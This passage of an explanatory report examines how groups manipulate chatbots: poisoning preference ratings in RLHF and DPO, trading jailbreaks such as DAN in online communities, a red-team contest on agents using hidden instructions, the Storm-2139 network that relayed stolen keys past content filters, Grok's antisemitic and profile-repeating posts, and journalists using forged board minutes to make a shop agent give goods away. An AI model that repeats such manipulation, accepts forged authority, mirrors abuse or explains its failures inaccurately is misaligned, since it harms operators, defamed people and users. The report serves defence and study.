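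Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the dishonest ratings all shift the model in one direction, while honest ratings on unrelated subjects do not counteract them. If so, the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their share, and popularity protects a chatbot less than one might expect. However, they did not test shares below 1%, and a large operator may collect millions of ratings.

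The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animal and the financial news, the model went back to normal answers in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were dishonest. It took 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000 to get poisoned answers 16% of the time. A bad habit was easier to teach than a false fact. After only 200 dishonest ratings, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its answers to programming questions.

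The training method also made a difference. The main results come from a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This is far smaller than the rise from 5% to 65%, although the researchers call it comparable.

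All the ratings were simulated, and the setup had no filter for suspicious users or prompts. The researchers also got GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, to produce the falsehoods, but did not retrain it. Their experiments show that ratings can plant a claim in a small, unprotected model. The number of ratings needed to do the same to ChatGPT or Gemini is unknown.

### Limits on what ratings can do

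The simplest defence is to cap the number of ratings that count from each user. If an attack needs 100 dishonest ratings and the cap is five, one person needs 20 accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a phone-verified account costs $3 a month, so 20 would cost $60 a month. A cap therefore stops a casual troll but barely slows a group that runs many accounts.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculated how much one false preference affects DPO training on a simplified type of model. At each step, training adjusts the parameters according to a gradient, a vector to which every comparison between two replies contributes. Let *v* be the difference between the two replies' feature vectors, β a training constant, and *s* the probability that the model gives to the honest preference. An honest comparison contributes β(*s* − 1)*v*. Reversing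 the preference changes this to β*sv*, so one lie shifts the gradient by β*v*, whatever the model has already learned.

The honest data would pull the model away from the behaviour an attacker wants, with a gradient *g*. To produce that behaviour, the attacker must find lies whose shifts cancel *g*. Each shift has a length of at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖*g*‖/2β lies. More honest ratings on the same subject can make *g* longer and increase the number of lies needed, while ratings on other subjects may not help. This fits Hillel and colleagues' explanation of their results.

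The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), turned this into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume that at most *K* of *N* comparisons are false, and discard the *K* that would do the most damage if they were. Any remaining lies can shift the average gradient by at most *K*δ/(*N* − *K*), where δ is the largest shift a single remaining comparison could cause. With 10,000 comparisons and 100 lies, that is about 1% of δ. This guarantee holds even if the liars are the majority on an item and have perfect records, because the method doesn't try to identify them. However, the operator has to guess *K*, and loses honest comparisons that may be among the most informative. The proofs cover only the simplified models, and the experiments beyond them are preliminary.

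Other researchers want to remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training rule as strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The definition covers only one rater changing their ratings while everyone else's stay fixed, so a rule could satisfy it and still be vulnerable to a group that lies together.

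An operator can also train a chatbot without ratings where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and some coding. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. But no program can check whether a joke is funny or an answer about a mayor is fair, so operators still have reason to ask users for ratings.

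### Has it happened since Tay?

Public ratings shape deployed chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant whose developers trained a reward model on users' "Love" reactions. The developers combined this model with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety because, on its own, it mainly rewarded a positive tone.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed by favouring agreeable replies. The ratings came from millions of people acting for their own reasons, with no coordinated group involved.

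The episode also tested human review. Automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches. Reviewers had noticed a change that affected nearly every conversation, but they would be much less likely to notice a false claim about one obscure person.

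The lack of known attacks since Tay is only weak evidence that none has succeeded, because operators rarely publish their ratings or explain how they use them, and a planted claim would look like an ordinary mistake to an outsider. Groups may also have had little reason to try. An attacker who submits ratings cannot tell whether or when the operator will use them, while text planted on the web can reach a chatbot's answers without any retraining.

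## How do groups find and share prompts that break a chatbot's rules?

Groups that look for jailbreaks get faster results than groups that submit dishonest ratings, because the chatbot's reply shows at once whether an attempt worked. People have traded working prompts on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites since soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best prompts of 2023 worked almost every time. Shared prompts were much less reliable by 2025, but participants in a large contest that year still got every model they attacked to break its rules.

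### The life of a shared prompt

Users told ChatGPT to play "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character who had supposedly broken free of OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that the earliest DAN prompt in their data appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants were circulating elsewhere on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service whose communities people join by invitation. Some versions gave the character points that it lost whenever it refused a request, while others claimed that ChatGPT was running in a special mode for developers.

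Communities tested these prompts as well as collecting them. On Reddit and Discord, people discussed in the comments whether a prompt still worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes the voting system on JailbreakChat, a website active from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and members voted for those that worked and against those that failed. Members could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could move down the page.

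Most of the site's prompts were general-purpose, and users added their own forbidden requests. Someone could therefore find a weakness without any interest in the harm others might do with it.

Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord comments asking people not to post the prompts publicly, to keep them from being detected.

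Once an operator notices a popular prompt, it can train the model to refuse that prompt or add a filter. Users then look for wording that gets past the change. The original DAN and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against them. By then users had moved on to longer prompts that combined several tricks.

### A few regulars and many passers-by

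Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. If those jailbreaks were all different, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its user quickly adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

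The study is often cited for finding 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts. The researchers measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were close enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into clusters. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), however, refers to 131 communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which makes them sound like groups of people.

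About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. In tests, prompts from the small clusters succeeded nearly as often as those from the larger ones, 64% of the time compared with 69%. Effectiveness therefore can't fully explain why the larger clusters spread, although Shen and colleagues suggest it as the reason. Many effective prompts never became popular, and an operator that patches only popular ones will miss them.

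### How well the 2023 prompts worked

To measure success, the researchers had GPT-4 generate 30 questions in each of 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and reviewed them by hand. They combined every question with 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, and repeated each combination five times. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question. The table shows some results for GPT-3.5, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

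| Category | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| All 13 categories | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |

The overall average of 69% overstates the prompts' effect, since the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It would write political campaign material for anyone who asked, and some jailbreaks made it less likely to, because the character they created had no interest in politics. The figures for fraud and illegal activity are a better measure of the prompts' effect. GPT-4's overall results were nearly the same as GPT-3.5's, and five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both.

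The earliest of those five had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. Tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 are better evidence of how long prompts keep working. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. Most of the prompts therefore still worked after the June update but had stopped working by November.

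The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognise the prompts, whatever the user was asking for. Small changes weakened this defence. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. The average across all the prompts stayed below 40%, but an attacker usually needed fewer than ten altered copies to find one that did better than the original. A forum with thousands of members could easily test that many. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

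### What has changed since 2023

Prompts from the same kinds of communities now fail much more often. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that monitors jailbreaks as they appear online, found that jailbreaks from Discord worked in 2.8% of tests, those from Reddit in 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub in 1.3%. The models and questions differ from those in the 2023 study, so these figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Even at a 2.8% success rate, someone making 100 independent tries would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

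Discord was also the first place 42.9% of the jailbreaks appeared. According to *PrompTrend*, operators who watch only formal collections see attacks after a community has refined them. Discord may have become more important since then. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum that had grown from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that many of the forum's users were moving to Discord. Reddit said the forum had broken its rule against interfering with the site's normal use, but didn't explain how. X announced terms that prohibited jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

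The prompts may not have become more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It also found that chatbots' replies became less toxic over time. The study concludes that defenders are outpacing users, who are limited by human ingenuity, and that academic research may be the only source of new and complex attacks.

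Skilled people outside universities clearly do invent complex attacks, but when they report them privately, the attacks rarely appear in records of everyday conversations. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Some of these testers had submitted their jailbreaks to Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, and others worked at government institutes in Britain and the United States. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with ciphers, and some combined several techniques. Complexity is also a poor measure of danger, since Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between a prompt's length and its success.

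In 2026 The Verge described a move from fixed prompts to long conversations in which the user gradually persuades the model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* summarises earlier experiments in which emotional appeals, claims of authority and logical arguments made jailbreaks substantially more successful. More capable models were sometimes easier to persuade, possibly because they follow arguments better.

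Patching gives users a reason to switch from pasted prompts to persuasion. An operator can recognise a block of text that thousands of people have pasted more easily than a conversation that unfolds differently each time. But persuasion is harder to share, since a newcomer can't simply copy it and has to adapt any advice to each of the chatbot's replies. If The Verge is right about the trend, communities may now depend more on their skilled members, and fewer people may be able to reproduce each discovery.

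Software can do some of this work. The same summary describes a method in which one model writes and revises jailbreaks for another without human help. Another program repeatedly altered existing prompts and succeeded more than 90% of the time against early versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from weak examples. One person with such a program can do much of the testing and editing that used to need a community.

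### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

The best public record of what a large group can do comes from a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for prizes worth $171,800. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest on its website, and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it.

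The targets were agents, chatbots that can also take actions such as buying goods or opening files. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a set of rules and a goal for the attacker. In one, a shopping assistant had been given its user's age, 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Contestants didn't know which model they were facing. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and government experts decided appeals.

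Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's main measure is the share of sessions with an agent in which contestants succeeded, which was 12.7%. This rate was 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. Every model failed repeatedly. Common methods included text made to look like new instructions from the operator or like the model's own reasoning.

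Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for. Those that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. One template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, produced violations in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three versions of Gemini and in 33% on two other companies' models. A community that finds an attack on one chatbot can therefore try it on others, including those whose operators have not seen it.

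The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models. Every attack in the set had already worked at least once, so these rates are closer to what someone could achieve with a community's list of its best prompts than to a beginner's chances. The models have since been superseded, but a model's general ability had little connection to its resistance to attack in the contest, so newer, more capable models are not necessarily safer.

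### How far a contest resembles a hostile crowd

The contest resembled an online raid in its size and persistence. Contestants made about 900 attempts each on average and could adjust an attack as soon as they saw the result. They also seem to have improved with practice. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it was because it was added late, when contestants presumably knew more about what worked.

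Most contestants probably weren't motivated mainly by money, since the prize fund averaged about $86 per contestant, or less than $3 per success. The scoring rules may have influenced them more. Prizes rewarded the total number of successes and the speed of reaching them, which encouraged contestants to repeat a trick that worked. A group that wants one humiliating screenshot would stop after the first success.

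Contestants had a reason to keep a good method to themselves until the prizes were decided, while forum members gain status by publishing one, so a hostile community of the same size might learn faster. But contestants had permission to attack. On a public chatbot, they would have risked losing their accounts, and no judge would have told them whether a dangerous answer was correct.

The contest is good evidence that a determined crowd can find flaws in any of the models tested. Its success rates are less useful for predicting how often attacks on a particular chatbot would succeed, because the crowd would choose its own goals and the operator could respond during the attack.

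### Selling access: Storm-2139

Some groups sell ways around a chatbot's rules to customers who lack the skill or patience to find them. The best-documented example is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Most of what is known about it comes from Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) and public statements, so it rests on one side's allegations.

The network used the Azure OpenAI Service, through which approved businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. The network allegedly opened this service, which is not a public chatbot, to anyone who visited a website. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, to produce prohibited images. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint says Microsoft doesn't know exactly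 how the group obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a blog post, says members scraped exposed credentials from public sources.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them, often at several prices. One program offered a simple screen for requesting images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Another relayed the requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached and collected the results. The software also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewording requests to make them safer. It reported when a filter had rejected a request, which made it easier to work out what the filters would allow.

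According to the complaint, users produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint describes seven users, four of whom made such images. The other three gained access but apparently did not break the content rules. In one email to Microsoft's lawyers, the sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have belonged to a rival part of the network.

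Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (date from Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). By 10 January a judge had authorised the company to seize a website central to the operation. The case stayed secret until that month, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

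After the seizure, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details. This reaction shows that members were alarmed, but not that they stopped. Microsoft takes it as evidence of a powerful deterrent but has published no figures on misuse before and after the seizure. Several defendants allegedly had their own versions of the relay software, some of which worked with other companies' models, and seizing one website would not have removed those versions.

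Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations that runs to June 2026, says the action cut off the group's revenue. Its entry on the group mentions no arrest or judgment, while its entries on two other criminal services report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The lawsuit probably made this network harder to run, but it is not publicly known whether it led to any punishment.

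### Does open sharing help defenders?

People who publish jailbreaks often argue that publicity forces companies to fix them. Rumman Chowdhury, the lead coordinator of the mass test at DEF CON in 2023, described a haphazard process to TRT World, in which someone's discovery went viral on Twitter and the company might then fix it if the result was bad enough or the person was influential. Private reports may also get little response. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, and only one had acknowledged them when they submitted their paper.

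Researchers also use public collections of these prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of jailbreak detection, drew on one called JailbreakChat. An operator without its own security team may learn of an attack only because somebody posted it.

Yet publicity led to fixes only slowly in 2023. The most popular prompts were on open websites where OpenAI could read them, and most still worked on the June version of GPT-3.5. Abusers could use them immediately, without the skill needed to find them. The contest also showed that prompts can transfer between models, so a post that leads one company to act can expose several others. Small changes in wording can revive a patched prompt, so a published example may remain useful as a starting point after it stops working.

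Organisers of private programmes try to keep the benefits of sharing prompts without exposing them to the public. A bug bounty gives the company time to respond before anyone else sees the attack, and it pays people who might otherwise seek an audience. At DEF CON, Chowdhury's team planned to spend months on a report to inform the public about common weaknesses, rather than publish each successful prompt on the day. However, outsiders must trust the company to act. Allowing the finder to publish a general description after a deadline would keep some pressure on the company.

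No study cited here measures both the harm that published jailbreaks cause and the fixes they bring about, so whether to publish them is a matter of judgement. The case against immediate publication is stronger for exact wording that still works, because people can copy it in seconds and a fix can take months. Microsoft made a similar choice when it left the prompts and images out of its lawsuit filings. There is more reason to publish a general description of a weakness, because it helps defenders know what to look for and leaves an abuser with most of the work.

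Closing public forums is harder to justify on the same grounds. Reddit's ban made prompts harder for casual users to find, but committed members could move theirs to private Discord servers, where operators and researchers have more trouble seeing them.

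## How do many users steer a chatbot in a shared conversation?

In a public thread, a chatbot reads what several people have written before answering one person, and it posts the answer under its own name. Users can steer it without a jailbreak, for instance by filling the thread with hostile posts or by putting text in a profile that the chatbot later repeats.

Earlier posts can affect a reply even if none of them contains a command. The model may use them as evidence. In one exchange that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok told a user that demand sustained Ontario's black market for guns, and cited other people's discussion on X. The model may also copy a thread's style, because a reply in the same tone is often the most plausible continuation.

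A chatbot that copies the hostility in a thread also adds to it. Suppose two of the four posts in a thread about the mayor are abusive. If the chatbot matches their tone, three of the five posts are now abusive. One more abusive user and one more matching reply make it five out of seven, two of them from the chatbot. This can happen without anyone planning it. If a stranger then asks a neutral question, the chatbot answers with all seven posts in its context.

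Most of Grok's replies attract less attention than human ones. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses than human replies in the same thread. Users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often, 0.68 times on average compared with 0.55, but the difference is close to the margin of error.

### Grok's 16 hours in July 2025

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, indicated that he wanted the chatbot to be less "politically correct", and on 4 July 2025 he declared that xAI had improved it significantly (Ha, 2025, *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*). On 7 July xAI changed Grok's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

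Another change took effect at about 11 pm Pacific time that day. xAI later said that an update to the software around the model had accidentally added outdated instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about a woman it identified as Cindy Steinberg. Users pointed out that it had the wrong person and seemed to be relying on far-right troll accounts, CBS News reported. Grok admitted the error several times, then continued the abuse, sometimes in the same conversation.

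xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and turned off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 pm, just over 16 hours after the update. People could still use Grok privately, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

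xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its usual values. They also made it reinforce any leanings that users had already introduced in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction about tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to follow earlier posts when it should have refused. An operator might reasonably write such a line to make a chatbot less stiff, but in a hostile thread it gives the most abusive participants control over the chatbot's manner.

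The company deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt. It also tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had produced the bad replies, then turned the public account back on that Saturday. In the revised prompt, the company told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that posts on X were biased, The Decoder reported.

The published replies later caused another problem, because deleting a post from a thread doesn't stop a chatbot from finding what other people have written about it. When people asked Grok 4, the latest model, for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). xAI changed the prompts again.

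### Were the users to blame?

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Some of Grok's replies support this. One user asked for a plan to break into the home of Will Stancil, a political commentator, and Grok gave one that included preparations for a sexual assault. Stancil considered suing, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*.

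Other Grok replies are harder to explain by user manipulation. Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references when nobody had prompted it to. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", as Ha noted, and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok.

The timing is also evidence that users alone did not cause the outbreak. X had hostile users before 7 July and after the fix, but the outbreak followed a change in Grok's instructions. When Grok returned, some people complained about the fix and demanded "MechaHitler" back, and Grok refused in the replies Engadget quoted. These are only a handful of posts, but they suggest that similar users had much less success against different instructions.

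xAI's finding and Musk's remark are partly compatible. Users supplied hostile material, and Grok complied too readily. But xAI traced that readiness to instructions the company itself had added, which Musk's remark left out. In a later letter to members of Congress, xAI attributed the posts to an "unintended update", Jewish Insider reported.

xAI's finding warrants caution too, because the company investigated itself and did not publish the results of its experiments. It blamed old code that nobody meant to use, but on the same day it also deliberately changed the system prompt in a way that encouraged politically incorrect claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much that change contributed.

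None of these reports identifies an organised group. xAI said it turned off Grok's replies because of "increased abusive usage", which could mean that many people joined in after seeing what the chatbot was posting. If so, users worsened a failure that xAI had started.

### Slanders in the profile, August 2026

In August 2026, X users discovered that Grok would repeat a profile's text word for word if asked. They put statements in their profiles, including a false accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination, and Grok posted both in public replies. X soon removed the posts and banned some accounts, but screenshots kept circulating, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*.

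Tay's users had dictated abuse in their messages ten years earlier. Abuse is harder to catch in a profile, because a request to repeat the profile looks harmless and a filter that checks only the request will let the abuse through.

When users asked what had happened, Grok replied that a "prompt-injection glitch" was the cause. Its reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to its operator's logs and can produce a plausible explanation from whatever it has just read, including users' own theories. Grok had already given a doubtful explanation on 8 July 2025. PolitiFact reported that at about 6 pm Eastern time, minutes before xAI turned off its replies, Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration". xAI investigated and blamed the added instructions, finding that the problem was independent of the underlying model.

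It is also doubtful that the episode was indirect prompt injection, although IBTimes UK described it that way too. The reported profiles contained statements, and the user openly told Grok to repeat them. Grok apparently distinguished the profile text from the user's instruction and followed a request it should have refused.

By mid-August neither xAI nor Musk had made a formal statement, and X had announced no changes in response. Press coverage is thin, and the reports may not be independent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), credits its account to the technology site Futurism, and IBTimes UK gives much the same details and quotations. The basic method is clear enough from these reports, but neither states how many people took part or whether they had organised beforehand.

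### Toxic replies in @GrokSet

@GrokSet, a dataset that Migliarini and colleagues assembled, gives a broader view of Grok's everyday behavior than scandals do. It contains about 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025. A toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09% of them, which implies that Grok wrote roughly 400,000 of the posts.

Of the 366 flagged replies, 150 were obscene, 63 were insults, 36 were sexually explicit and 117 were toxic in a more general way. The detector found no threats and no attacks on people for their identity. Three annotators then reviewed all the flagged replies to see what had led to them.

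They found two main patterns. In the first, a user asked Grok to adopt a persona. For example, after someone posted a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal, another user asked Grok to translate it with added curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did. This shows how one participant can have a chatbot rewrite another's words in public.

The other pattern was tone mirroring, in which Grok copied a user's aggressive language. One person asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok answered with a scientific explanation full of profanity. The researchers found no case in which Grok complied with a direct request for something dangerous, such as instructions for making a bomb.

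The paper does not report how many of the 366 replies each pattern accounts for, or how often the same requests failed. Grok did resist some requests. When a user asked how a cartoon princess would deal with "Jewish subversion", it described her courage and friends but rejected the antisemitic premise. It also tended to answer provocation with a joke and a change of subject.

The 0.09% rate of toxic replies is a lower bound because X deleted some replies. If X had deleted one toxic reply for every one that remained, the true rate would be about 0.18%. Nobody outside the company knows how many replies it deleted, and moderators are most likely to remove the toxic replies that the rate is meant to count.

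The data can miss a lot. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic abuse for hours, yet the detector found no identity attacks in the whole collection. One likely reason is that posts were deleted. The sample was also small. The researchers were then collecting about 150 conversations per six-hour period, half their usual number, so the 16-hour incident would have yielded only about 400 threads. The detector also used high thresholds, so it could easily have missed a bigoted claim in calm language.

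The figure is a better lower bound on coarse language than on harm. It includes swearing that users asked for and probably enjoyed, but would exclude a polite, false claim that the mayor sold the park to a relative. The data also contain little direct evidence of groups steering the chatbot. The most common thread length was three posts, and in large threads most participants did not interact closely with one another. Many of the flagged replies may have required prompting from only one user.

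### Seventy journalists and a vending machine

A newsroom trial in late 2025 shows in more detail what happens when many people try to influence one chatbot. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks with Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude that ran a shop in the newspaper's office. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, a startup, to find weaknesses. Claudius was given $1,000 and told to make a profit. It chose stock, set prices and talked to customers in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

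When only a handful of staff were in the channel, Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions and rejected requests for cigarettes and underwear. The newspaper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

The reporter Katherine Long spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another journalist, Rob Barry, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. It set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain why the loss in the article's headline is only hundreds of dollars.

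For the second stage, Anthropic introduced a newer model and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. The free offers stopped, and for a while Claudius again refused discounts and special orders. Then Long produced a forged document that made staff enjoyment part of the company's purpose, and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all for-profit sales.

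Claudius told its supervisor, Seymour Cash, that the minutes looked fabricated. Seymour Cash replied that Long must get one of several named colleagues to confirm the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again. Both agents had recognised the likely fraud, so protecting the shop required a rule that neither could waive, not just better detection.

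Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the supervisor, Seymour Cash, performed in earlier tests at the company's offices. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business money. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor may have been a hindrance, partly because it used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

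Simple procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time before answering. This made its offers less generous and more realistic.

One person can also steer a chatbot in a shared conversation by falsely reporting what the group wants. When Anthropic's employees voted on the supervising agent's name, one of them told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular option. Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after further confusion, announced that an employee had become the actual chief executive.

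Other participants can also correct a chatbot. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. But a chatbot that accepts any confident correction will also accept one that cites an invented rule.

The trial doesn't show how much the size of the group mattered. The Soviet story came largely from Long's own persistence, and the first few users may not have tried very hard. But because users shared a channel, one person's success lowered prices for everyone. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated instructions and conversations had filled Claudius's context, making it lose track of its goals. If they are right, 70 people can cause trouble just by talking a lot. Claudius had fewer safeguards than the Claude models that ordinary customers use, so its losses are a poor guide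 to how easily people could manipulate those models.

### Defences for a shared conversation

An operator can start by reviewing the instructions it gives its chatbot. A chatbot can reply in the user's language and understand slang without copying a thread's hostility, and xAI's experiments suggest that telling its chatbot to reflect the tone of a post was a serious mistake. The operator also needs to test such instructions on long, hostile threads before release, because an instruction that works well in a friendly exchange may fail there. xAI ran simulations of this kind after the July failure.

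Separating quoted text from instructions addresses a different weakness. The software can label each post with its author, so that the model takes commands only from the person asking the question and gives other people's posts no more authority than a web page. This offers less protection against a hostile tone, which influences the model even when the posts contain no commands. It would also have done little in August 2026, when the command came from the person whose commands the model was meant to take.

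For important actions, the software itself should separate the power to suggest from the power to approve. Claudius could have kept suggesting prices while a program required approval from a particular manager's account before any price fell to zero. A forged document in the channel then could not have cut prices to zero, even if it convinced the agents.

Verbatim repetition is easier to block. Software can compare each reply with the user's message, the profile and the thread before posting it, and stop it if a long run of words matches. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so users can't get past it by persuading the model. But they can still ask for a translation or a paraphrase. A blanket ban would also interfere with legitimate quotation when people ask a chatbot to check a claim. The operator could allow short quotations if the reply names their author. But a cropped screenshot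 might show only the quoted words under the chatbot's name, so threats and accusations against real people need a stricter rule.

A crowd has less influence over a chatbot that reads fewer posts. An operator could leave out profiles unless a question requires them, and supply only the post under discussion and the asker's own messages. Most threads in @GrokSet were short, so the chatbot would lose little, but in longer ones it might miss an important correction. Keeping only the most recent posts would work poorly, because a group can post last. The operator can also clear an agent's accumulated conversation at intervals and restore its original instructions, which might have helped Claudius if its full context was the problem.

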